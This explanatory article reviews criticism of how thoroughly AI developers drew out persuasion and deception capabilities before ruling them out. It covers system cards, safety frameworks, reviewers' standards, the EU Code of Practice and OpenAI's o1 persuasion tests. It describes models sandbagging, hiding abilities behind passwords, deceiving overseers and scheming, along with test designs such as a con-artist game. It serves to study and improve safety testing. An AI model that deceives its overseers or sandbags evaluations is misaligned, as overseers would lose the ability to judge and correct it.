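# Criticism of how hard AI developers tried before ruling out dangerous persuasion and deception

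## What it takes to show that a model cannot persuade or deceive

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe its safety tests and their results. Many cards cover dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, talking large numbers of people into false beliefs, or deceiving the people who supervise the model. Where the results look reassuring, the developer makes a rule-out, which is a conclusion that the model lacks a dangerous level of the capability.

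Since the end of 2024, outside reviewers have disputed many of AI developers' conclusions that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They object mainly that the developers did not try hard enough to find out whether the models were dangerous. Much of the best-known criticism is about tests of biology, hacking and AI research, and applies to persuasion and deception only by inference, though a smaller part is directly about them.

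### What hangs on a rule-out

A developer's safety policy sets thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* set thresholds for persuasion. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reproduces its rules. OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including persuasion, both without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation"). It could release a model only if all the post-mitigation grades were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower. A post-mitigation "medium" for persuasion therefore allowed release, while a "high" would have blocked it until safeguards lowered the grade.

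The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical must also have them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. In a typical rule-out under this framework, OpenAI reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that the two models "do not reach the High threshold" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement.

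Persuasion is missing from that list because OpenAI had dropped it. The second version of the Preparedness Framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company judged that persuasion did not fit. Deception by the model appears only in "research categories", which have no High or Critical threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a company has to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the website AI Lab Watch, supported the removal, though its author remained "somewhat worried" about manipulation and deception.

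Other companies' policies were hardly more complete. In the December 2025 edition of METR's survey, nine of twelve companies had capability thresholds, and of those nine only Google DeepMind listed manipulation among the threats it covers. The chipmaker NVIDIA also listed manipulation but had no capability thresholds. This changed somewhat in 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has capability thresholds for harmful manipulation and loss of control, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet regulatory obligations, has risk tiers for both.

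A developer can also report that it could not rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of internal tests on its upcoming model Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical level of hacking capability.

### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a test. Suppose the model chats with volunteers and tries to change their minds about a tax. In rough order of strength, the tester can:

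1. prompt plainly, describing the task in a sentence or two and scoring whatever comes out;
2. tune the prompt, rewriting the instructions many times, adding examples of persuasive conversations and keeping the wording that works best;
3. allow several attempts, for instance by having the model draft ten replies and sending the strongest;
4. build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a set procedure (here perhaps web search, notes on what the volunteer has said, and a step for planning the next argument);
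5. remove refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version that the developer trained to follow instructions but not to refuse;
6. fine-tune for the task, which means training the finished model further on conversations that did change minds, or rewarding it whenever a volunteer shifts.

A serious effort combines several of these methods. Refusals need separate treatment because they are weak evidence about ability. A model that declines to argue for a tax scores zero because of its safety training, even if it could have argued persuasively. METR (2024) classes such refusals as "spurious" failures in its elicitation guidelines, since a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. It tells testers to fix them and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success.

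The order is a rule of thumb, though some experimental evidence supports the top of it. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well. But those models were deliberately trained to hide the ability, and an ordinary model may underperform for other reasons.

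No one has settled how hard evaluators should try to raise a model's score before concluding that it lacks a capability. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggests that a second team then try to improve it. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that there will always be some further way to raise a score, and treats the right amount of effort as an open question.

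Developers have made different promises about how hard they will try to bring out a model's capabilities in testing. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's December survey included such a promise. Anthropic promised to test models without safety training and to do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. Microsoft promised either fine-tuning on the tested capability or good prompts and scaffolds. Google DeepMind referred to "appropriate scaffolding". OpenAI promised to test a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best scaffolds available, and mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what it would do if it were releasing the model's weights. OpenAI's first framework had promised more. All four policies allow a developer to skip task-specific fine-tuning, so critics who object to its omission are often asking for more than the company promised.

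### Why a test score is not enough

When a model succeeds at a task, the tester knows it can do at least that much. When it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have brought it out. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability, but ruling out a dangerous capability requires an upper bound, which means some assurance that no relevant actor will get the model over the threshold by trying harder.

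Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything it can do. In their example from hacking, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory bug, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Hacking rewards tools and retries in a way that conversation may not, so this result is not a reason to expect an equally large jump in persuasion. But the first score was a result of under-elicitation, where a model scores lower than it would with more effort from testers, and that could happen in tests of persuasion too.

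OpenAI's 2025 framework accepts that testing can underestimate a model's capabilities. It describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and says the company takes this uncertainty into account. AI Lab Watch replied that testing is meant to establish an upper bound. A developer can get one, it argued, by adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would add, but OpenAI's framework has no such buffer.

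An invented case shows what the buffer has to do. A developer sets its persuasion threshold at 95 on a 100-point test. Its model scores 85 with well-tuned prompts and no fine-tuning. The score is below the threshold, but the rule-out holds only if stronger elicitation would add less than 10 points. In symbols:

score + gain from untried elicitation < threshold

The developer measured the score and chose the threshold, but nobody has measured how much fine-tuning would raise the score, and the whole dispute is about that. If fine-tuning added 6 points to the company's previous model on the same test, 91 is a fair guess for this one and the rule-out holds. If it added 12, the same published score gives a guess of 97 and the rule-out fails.

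Chance also reduces the margin. In its example protocol, METR (2024) advises a developer who wants 95% confidence to keep rerunning the tests until the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else to treat the model as above it. If the interval around a score of 85 runs from 81 to 89, the room for better elicitation, measured from the top of the interval, shrinks from 10 points to 6. The 6-point gain that looked safe earlier would then bring the score exactly to the threshold.

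The distance between a model's score and the threshold also matters. A model that scored 30 would need to gain 65 points to reach 95, so a missing round of fine-tuning would be a much weaker objection, though still a relevant one, since GPT-4 Turbo gained 95 points. A developer can also build the allowance into the threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with hacking, recommends conservative thresholds partly because testers cannot be sure their fine-tuning was good enough. Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 has the same effect as a 15-point buffer, and the invented model would then fail.

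It is less clear how a developer should arrive at the middle term. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which is about models that deceive their developers, says a developer can either elicit until performance is close to the model's ceiling or know how to extrapolate to that ceiling from the observed score. It describes the science of both as "nascent". *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical treatment of such testing, leaves the upper-bound version of its model as an open question. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a more modest demand in *Declare and Justify*. They say developers should state their assumption that elicitation was adequate, give reasons for it and let outside experts review them.

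Barnett and Thiergart's pessimism is more compatible with AI Lab Watch's buffer than it looks, because they make an exception for misuse by people. In those cases testers need only outdo the likely attackers, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning and models without safety training. Persuasion is mostly a misuse risk. A propagandist with an ordinary account can rewrite prompts, retry and build scaffolds, but usually cannot retrain the model, so a developer could estimate the limit of what such attackers can get out of it (unless the weights leak or the company sells fine-tuning). When a model deceives on its own initiative, there is no human attacker whose abilities set that limit. Testers would have to elicit close to everything the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that they have. Ruling out dangerous persuasion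 therefore looks attainable with effort, while ruling out deception would take much more.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes a model's capabilities, meaning its skills, from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, though its author admits to having no precise way of telling them apart. This is usually a minor problem in persuasion tests, because the tester instructs the model to persuade, so the score reflects skill unless the model refuses.

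Deception tests are messier. A common design puts the model in a situation where a lie would pay, then watches whether it lies and gets away with it. The result multiplies two quantities:

rate of successful deception = how often the model tries × how often it succeeds when it tries

A model that deceives its overseer in 2 runs out of 100 may have tried every time and been caught in 98, or tried only twice and succeeded both times. Only the first case supports ruling out the capability, and the 2% rate alone is not enough to tell which case it is. OpenAI's 2025 framework combines the two factors in its definition of the research category that includes deception, which covers a model's "ability and propensity" to undermine safeguards.

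Testers have reasons for not measuring a model's skill at deception separately from its tendency to deceive. Ordering a model to deceive, or fine-tuning it to, gives better evidence of skill but none about what it would do unprompted. Fine-tuning can also teach the skill it was meant to reveal. Redwood Research's example is a model that behaves harmfully only when a particular date appears in the prompt. Its author thinks even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this. Developers therefore have a reasonable argument for not training a model to deceive, at least where the training would closely resemble the test.

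A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. Sandbagging is itself a form of deception, so a model good enough at deceiving could lower its own score on a deception test. Redwood Research's author argues that developers who can show sandbagging is unlikely may rely on prompting a helpful-only model, and that others should use task-specific fine-tuning to remove it. He thought models at the time were barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires. Those models are now several generations old, so a developer who relies on his judgement today has to make the case again for current models.

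### Four complaints

Critics of particular cards, including AI Lab Watch and SaferAI, which apply written standards of their own, come back to the same few points:

- The developer did not fine-tune the model for the task.
- The scaffold was thin, with few tools or little chance to plan and retry.
- The developer tested an earlier snapshot, a version saved at some point in training, and released a different one.
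- The card leaves unclear whether the tests used a helpful-only model or a safety-trained one, which refuses harmful requests.

Testing a model without fine-tuning or with a thin scaffold tends to produce too low a score, and the size of the error depends on the task. A thin scaffold probably lowers the score less when the model argues with a volunteer in a chat window, where it has little use for tools, than when it must keep up a deception over a long series of actions.

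If a developer doesn't say whether it tested a helpful-only model, that is first a flaw in the reporting. If it did test one, the score stands, and adding a sentence to say so answers the critic. If it tested only the safety-trained version, refusals may have lowered the persuasion score, and honesty training may have made the model attempt deception less often without making it any less capable of it.

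Testing an earlier version of a model can understate or overstate what the released model can do. OpenAI, for example, ran its persuasion tests for o1 on an earlier version than the one it released. Later training often adds skill, so the earlier version would score too low. But later training can also add refusals or pull the model towards other kinds of work, and then the earlier version would score too high, which is the safer error. In its guidelines, METR tells evaluators who have several versions to use the one that performs best or justify their choice. Running some of the same tests on both versions and publishing both scores would settle most arguments of this kind.

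## AI Lab Watch and SaferAI: the standards the reviewers apply

Two reviewers have written down what they expect of a developer's tests. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, and he mostly reads their test reports. SaferAI, a nonprofit, grades their safety policies. Both cover dangerous capabilities in general and devote only a small part of their work to persuasion and deception.

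### What counts as a good test

In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), Stein-Perlman collects practices that he says are not new. On elicitation, he wants developers to:

- fine-tune the model in general ways, for following instructions, using tools and acting on its own, and "maybe" for skills in the area they are testing;
- test a helpful-only model, and switch off any filters that would block its answers;
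- use good scaffolds and prompts, let the model reason step by step, and usually give it a web browser and a way to run code;
- allow many attempts where a real attacker would have many;
- read the transcripts to find out how often the model failed for trivial reasons, and fix those failures;
- publish enough detail for outsiders to judge all of this.

A company can satisfy the last point without revealing its scaffold. It can run the same model in the strongest open-source scaffold and compare the results, or report a score on a public test with a known baseline, such as SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software. OpenAI did something like this in its o1 card, which includes results from a public scaffold called Agentless. The check works well for coding but less well for persuasion, because a good score at fixing bugs is weak evidence that a company has found the prompts that make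 its model most persuasive.

The list also includes training the model on tasks similar to the test, but only as a bonus. A developer could therefore meet AI Lab Watch's standard by testing a helpful-only model with good scaffolds, without ever training it to persuade.

One commenter objected to this. The commenter wrote that fine-tuning on similar tasks is a standard way to find the most a general model can do on a particular task, and that a tester who skips it probably doesn't want to know the answer. The commenter also rejected the usual excuse that a test should reflect what customers experience, because companies often sell fine-tuning even for models whose weights they keep secret. Anyone assessing the risk of stolen weights, the commenter added, has to consider fine-tuning too.

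The commenter has a good case on persuasion wherever a company sells fine-tuning. A filter on customers' training data might catch instructions for making a pathogen, but persuasive conversations look much like ordinary sales or debating material. Where a company sells no fine-tuning and guards its weights well, treating fine-tuning as a bonus is defensible, provided the developer allows for what it might have added.

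Stein-Perlman says little about persuasion. He lists it as another "maybe" among the risks to test, and cares more about rapport-building, manipulation and deception than about shifting political opinions. For that reason he liked Google DeepMind's tests, in which a model tries to get someone to give money to charity, trust it or follow a suspicious link. He thought OpenAI's original test, on Americans' political opinions, reflected a less plausible threat, and found its newer tests, in which a model tries to manipulate GPT-4o, more realistic. These remarks concern what the companies chose to measure, and he does not accuse either company of drawing out too little of its model's persuasive ability.

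On deception, he asked OpenAI and Anthropic to test for scheming, where a model fakes good behaviour to gain power, or to let the outside testers at Apollo Research do it. He warned that his notes on individual tests were shallow because he had read the companies' reports but not looked at particular tasks.

### How large a margin makes up for weak testing

Stein-Perlman writes that weak elicitation is fine if the developer will be running the full test properly by the time a model reaches the danger level. When a model is far from dangerous, a full test can be needlessly expensive and may reveal little because the scores are all close to zero. The developer can then use an easier test that a model would pass well before it could pass the full one, or keep the full test, elicit weakly, and leave a safety margin large enough to make up for the missing effort.

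He then withdraws much of the concession. Fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools can improve results so much that a developer "basically has to use them". Even the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. The easiest way to work out how large a margin should be is therefore often to try the missing methods on at least one model.

The right margin also depends on whether the danger is theft of the weights or misuse by customers. For misuse by customers, it depends on how much access they have and whether the company can correct a mistake after release. Stein-Perlman accepts tests on an earlier snapshot if the margin is big enough. But if later training improves performance substantially, he thinks the developer needs either a very large margin or very good further training on the snapshot it tests.

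In its 2024 policy, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models each time effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, grew sixfold. A model could just miss setting off the alarm at one test and have almost six times the effective compute by the next, so the alarm needs a safety margin of at least sixfold. For self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself, the company's researchers had tentatively proposed an alarm that would mean the model was *likely within* a sixfold increase of the danger level. Stein-Perlman objected that the alarm should mean the model was almost certainly *more than* a sixfold increase away. With the proposed alarm, a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next.

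### Three scores that went up

In June 2025 Stein-Perlman published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which mainly criticizes companies for publishing strong results without explaining why they indicate safety. For instance, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI placed it below the threshold without explaining what result would have changed that decision.

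His second complaint is under-elicitation. Companies disclose too little for a systematic survey, so he supports the claim with a few examples that he calls "cherry-picked".

The first comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR, on which a score of 1 is roughly what a human expert achieves. On part of it, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had already obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, a gap ten times the one Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, said there might be a good reason for it, and asked the company to explain. He is right that it should, but it is unclear how much of the 0.30 gap comes from under-elicitation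 and how much from other differences in method.

Meta's buffer overflow hacking tests are a clearer example. GPT-4 Turbo's score on them rose from 5% to 100% when Google's researchers redid them. Stein-Perlman objects that Meta had treated the low scores as evidence of safety, though he does not think the model was dangerous even with the higher score. In his 2024 post he added that Meta acknowledged the problem in the next version of its tests, CyberSecEval 3, but still did no elicitation.

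Google DeepMind originally gave the model one attempt on its only AI research test and reported a score of about 0.15. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

Anthropic once had a rule that shows how much the counting matters. It planned to treat a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. If the tries are independent, the chance that such a model passes is

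1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

compared with 0.10 on a single attempt. By the time of Stein-Perlman's post, Anthropic was giving its models one attempt on AI research tasks.

Two of these three examples are about AI research and one is about hacking, so none of them tests persuasion or deception. Stein-Perlman also picked them to illustrate bad elicitation, so they don't show how far a typical score falls short. They do show that a capable company can publish a score far below what others achieve with the same model, and that the shortfall varies too much to apply a margin from one kind of test to another. The gains in the Meta and Google cases came without fine-tuning, so they support the complaint about thin scaffolds and single attempts but don't show how much a model would gain from being trained to persuade.

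Whether extra attempts matter depends on who is persuading or deceiving whom. A propagandist can ask for ten versions of an argument, try each on a small audience and send out the one that works best, so a single-attempt score is too low for that threat. A swindler with one victim may get only one conversation. A model that has to deceive its overseers repeatedly is less likely to succeed, because one detected lie can give it away. If each lie has a 90% chance of going undetected, the chance of telling ten undetected is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

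Stein-Perlman also started a companion website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine companies' capability tests in more detail. It was still in beta in June 2025. He soon reported, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and were relying on safeguards instead of ruling those capabilities out. This change did not affect the dispute over persuasion and deception tests.

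### Grades for what companies promise

SaferAI judges companies by their published policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Overall grades ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

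To do well on the elicitation criterion, a company has to justify why its methods will give an upper bound on what likely attackers could get out of the model with their resources. Stelling and colleagues mention testing a helpful-only model or one fine-tuned for the task, and want details such as how much computing power the fine-tuning used. A neighbouring criterion covers how a company allows for improvements to a model after its initial training, including ones that arrive after the tests, or how large a safety margin it leaves for them.

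| Company | Elicitation effort | Allowance for later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, xAI | 0% | 0% |

These grades barely affect the overall ones. Under SaferAI's weights, elicitation effort makes up only 1.5% of the total (30% of 40% of 50% of 25%).

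OpenAI's 90% looks generous. Stelling and colleagues write that the company commits to the criterion "almost word for word", but the criterion requires an upper bound, and in the passage they quote as support, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound. OpenAI says it allows for this, but SaferAI finds that assurance too vague and wants to know how large the allowance is, so it gives OpenAI 25% in the second column. This criticism is similar to AI Lab Watch's complaint about the missing buffer.

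The 90% also has little to do with persuasion or deception. OpenAI's promise to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses applies to tests in its "Tracked Categories", which include neither. For its research categories, which include deception, OpenAI promises to study the threats, work on measuring them better and share summaries of its findings where feasible. A critic who says that OpenAI under-elicited a model on a persuasion test therefore cannot cite this promise as one the company broke.

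Stelling and colleagues give Google DeepMind 50% because they read its statement that it will "seek to equip" models with appropriate scaffolding as an intention rather than a commitment, and because it doesn't show that its methods are thorough enough. They give it some credit for admitting that other people may put far more effort into elicitation than it does, and that it should test conservatively as a result. They also note that it replaced its fixed testing schedule with "regular" evaluations. But Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation, so its weaker promise at least applies to persuasion.

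SaferAI directly criticises companies for leaving persuasion out altogether. It gives Amazon and xAI 0% for explaining their exclusions because neither gives a reason for omitting persuasion. OpenAI gets 50% on the same criterion. It publishes its conditions for tracking a risk, but according to Stelling and colleagues it doesn't explain why the risks it excludes fail to meet them.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their method, which is that it grades promises. A company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. The method also can't distinguish a good process from a badly designed one. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, considered system cards and research papers. The later study excludes them, partly because cards vary too much in detail for the researchers to compare consistently.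 The percentages therefore don't measure how well a company tested a particular model. Assessing that requires comparing the promise with the card, as Steven Adler did for OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models.

SaferAI gave Meta's written policy the same 50% for elicitation as Google DeepMind's. But Stein-Perlman, who looked at what the companies did in practice, called Meta's elicitation on some hacking tests "extremely poor" and in 2024 ranked Google DeepMind first and Meta well behind. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, which it also graded. Anthropic's 75% is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026, after the grading had closed.

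### What companies disclose about their tests

In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compares what eight companies reported about elicitation for one recent model each. The entry for five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) is "Not Mentioned".

The other three developers disclosed a fair amount, nearly all of it about weapons, hacking and AI research. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported using helpful-only models in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and letting the model reason at length in its alignment tests of the model's behavior. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported using helpful-only models, scaffolds and special prompts "where relevant", but did not say which tests used which. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported using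 scaffolds and 50 retries in its tests for deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

Companies have disclosed some effort on deception, mostly Google DeepMind. The comparison has no entry for a persuasion test at any of the eight companies. It records only what they reported, and OpenAI's "where relevant" could cover almost anything, so the missing entries don't prove that the companies tested persuasion carelessly. Still, an outsider who wanted to defend one of their persuasion scores would have had very little evidence to cite. OpenAI could have removed much of the doubt about GPT-5 with a table listing each test and the version of the model it used. A survey by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, bears on the same question for Google's persuasion and deception tests.

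### The European Code of Practice

In the European Union, elicitation is now a matter of law as well as of companies' voluntary promises. The AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and these companies can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary and was developed by thirteen independent experts, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters state on artificialintelligenceact.eu that their working assumption is that it applies to about 5 to 15 companies.

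The Code's duty on elicitation is broader than most company promises. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. Their methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. Examples of suitable methods include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools, prompts and extra computing time. A company that skips fine-tuning hasn't automatically broken the Code, but it would have to argue that its other methods were state of the art and enough to match a determined attacker. The Code therefore gives some support to the commenter who wanted fine-tuning to be a basic requirement.

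According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code also requires companies to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must also work out scenarios of how it could arise in the real world. A company that signs the safety chapter can't drop persuasion from its assessment the way OpenAI dropped it from the Preparedness Framework. The manipulation and loss-of-control thresholds in Microsoft's and OpenAI's 2026 documents use the Code's names for these risks and probably exist partly because of the Code.

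Some of AI Lab Watch's ideas fit easily into this system. METR (2025) drew up a sample safety policy based on the Code. Its section on testing combines state-of-the-art elicitation with "appropriate safety margins", but nobody has yet quantified such a margin for manipulation.

The rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can ask for information, demand access to a model or have it recalled. A company that does not follow the Code may show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

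How to test for manipulation is less settled. The companies that signed the Code have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the European Commission's AI Office, to apply it consistently. At its third meeting, the taskforce discussed how to define realistic scenarios in which a model might manipulate people, for example through chatbots, apps or mass-distributed AI content. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports no agreed set of scenarios, only that further work is expected. The choice of scenarios affects elicitation, because testing a chatbot that talks to one person for an hour requires different prompts, tools and training from testing a system that writes thousands of posts and keeps the ones that spread.

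## OpenAI's o1 card: persuasion tested on an earlier version of the model

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. In the accompanying system card, OpenAI (2024) rated o1 Medium for persuasion, the highest grade that its rules allowed for release. It found o1's arguments about as persuasive as human ones, but ruled out a High rating because it judged that the model "does not outperform top human writers".

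Later that month Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had run the tests behind its risk ratings on an older and weaker version of o1. He was angriest about the tests of hacking and autonomous work, and criticized the persuasion results much less.

### The four persuasion tests

**ChangeMyView** takes its name from a Reddit forum with about four million members. People post an opinion there, for instance that guests should take off their shoes, and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose mind changes awards the winning reply a "delta". OpenAI turned the forum into a test in four steps:

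1. Collect existing posts, along with persuasive human replies to serve as the baseline.
2. Prompt each model to write a reply of its own.
3. Show human raters a post with either a human or an AI reply, and have them score the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
4. Gather 3,000 ratings and compare the human and AI scores.

OpenAI reports the result as a percentile, which it defines like this:

percentile = chance that a random model reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply

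GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all scored roughly 80 to 90. Ars Technica later put o1 itself in the high 80s.

The percentile can't show how a model compares with top human writers, which is the comparison OpenAI's rule-out depends on. Suppose raters give a 3 to 85% of the human replies and a 5 to the other 15%. A model whose replies all earn a 4 scores 85, though it loses to every one of the best human replies. A model whose replies all earn a 5 also scores 85, because it beats the 3s and only ties with the 5s, so no model could score higher in this example. OpenAI doesn't explain how it treats ties, and counting each as half a win would reduce the problem. The raters were also bystanders judging a single reply, so the test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

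In **the political test**, people saw two short social media messages from different models and picked the more persuasive one. OpenAI prompted each model to use several strategies, such as sarcasm, disparagement and reasoned argument, and only compared messages that came from the same prompt and took the same side. The helpful-only o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with the latest GPT-4o. The safety-trained o1 has no score because it refused to write the messages.

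**MakeMePay** is a game between two models. OpenAI tells one that it is a successful con artist whose goal is to manipulate someone who has just received money into making a payment. GPT-4o plays the target, with $100 and an instruction to be rational about spending it. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model it tested as the con artist and measured how often the target paid and what share of the possible $100,000 it handed over. The safety-trained o1 got a payment in 27% of conversations and received 4% of the money.

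**MakeMeSay** comes closest to testing deception. OpenAI gives one model, the manipulator, a secret codeword such as "crate". The manipulator has to get GPT-4o to say the word without saying it first or arousing suspicion. GPT-4o learns about the game only at the end, when it has to guess the codeword. The manipulator wins if GPT-4o said the word and can't identify it. OpenAI ran 32 games per codeword, and the o1 models won about 20 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did in the same role.

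Neither game seems to have counted towards the Medium rating. OpenAI labels both "contextual", and a later version of the card explains that contextual tests "do not inform risk levels within each category" (OpenAI, 2024). The explanation appears in an appendix about an unrelated set of reasoning puzzles, where readers interested in persuasion are unlikely to look. If the explanation also applies to the games, OpenAI based the rating on the two tests in which people judged a single piece of writing, and included the games, which involved a conversation, a victim and a hidden aim, only for information.

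### Safety training did not always lower the score

OpenAI took a sensible precaution against refusals. Its Safety Advisory Group, which sets the ratings, rated the helpful-only o1 Medium and then, to be cautious, gave the safety-trained version the same rating. OpenAI's Medium rating was therefore not only a result of the model refusing to persuade. The political test shows the precaution was necessary, since the safety-trained model alone would have produced no result.

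But the helpful-only version did not mark the top of what o1 could do. In MakeMePay it got paid in 24% of conversations, 3 points less often than the safety-trained version, though it took 5% of the money instead of 4%. That works out at roughly $21 per payment against $15. Chance could explain the 3-point gap. With 1,000 conversations on each side, its standard error is

√(0.27 × 0.73 / 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

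or about 2 points, so the gap is only about one and a half standard errors. Even so, removing the refusals had no clear benefit.

The pattern is easier to see in OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, which despite its title covers o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that OpenAI released before o1. It gives exact scores for o1-preview on the same four tests:

| Test | Helpful-only o1-preview | Safety-trained o1-preview |
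|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView percentile | 75.7 | 81.8 |
| Political messages, wins against GPT-4o | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| MakeMePay, conversations with a payment | 25.8% | 11.6% |
| MakeMePay, share of the money | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| MakeMeSay, games won | 49.8% | 49.0% |

Safety training more than halved the con artist's success, which OpenAI attributes mainly to the model refusing to play the part. It made almost no difference in MakeMeSay, probably because playing a word game breaks no rule. In both tests with human judges, the safety-trained model was more persuasive by 5 or 6 points.

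A likely reason is that the two versions differ in more than refusals. OpenAI trains its helpful-only models differently in the later stages, and the safety-trained model may have had more practice at writing answers that people like. A developer who wants the highest score therefore has to test both versions and keep the better result for each test. OpenAI could do that for ChangeMyView and the two games. It could not do so for o1's political messages because it had already added refusals for political persuasion, so the 47.1% may be a little low. If o1 had the same 5-point gap as o1-preview, a version with the full training and no refusals would have won about 52%. That is still close to even with GPT-4o and gives no reason to think o1 was at High.

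### How much room there was below High

The margin was smaller on ChangeMyView. OpenAI doesn't state in the card what score would have meant High. The closest it comes to giving a threshold is saying that it saw no "clear superhuman performance", which it places above the 95th percentile. A model in the high 80s is less than 10 percentile points below that.

The safety of a margin of that size depends on how much the elicitation methods OpenAI did not try would have raised the model's scores. OpenAI writes that it used extra training, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant" across its risk tests, but its description of the persuasion tests mentions only prompting. In the political test, it used many prompts to even out chance variation rather than to find the most persuasive approach, and reported one win rate for each model. A propagandist would find out whether sarcasm or reasoned argument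 worked better and drop the weaker one.

Another easy method is to draft several replies and keep the best, and a rough calculation shows how much this could raise the score. It assumes that ratings of human and model replies follow bell curves of equal width, and that o1 starts at 85. For each post, o1 writes 16 drafts and a second model picks one, agreeing only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.5). If the drafts for a single post vary as widely as the model's replies overall, the score rises to about 96. If they vary half as widely, it rises to about 91. The inputs are invented, and OpenAI's card gives no real ones, but both sets of assumptions are reasonable and they put o1 on opposite sides of the line.

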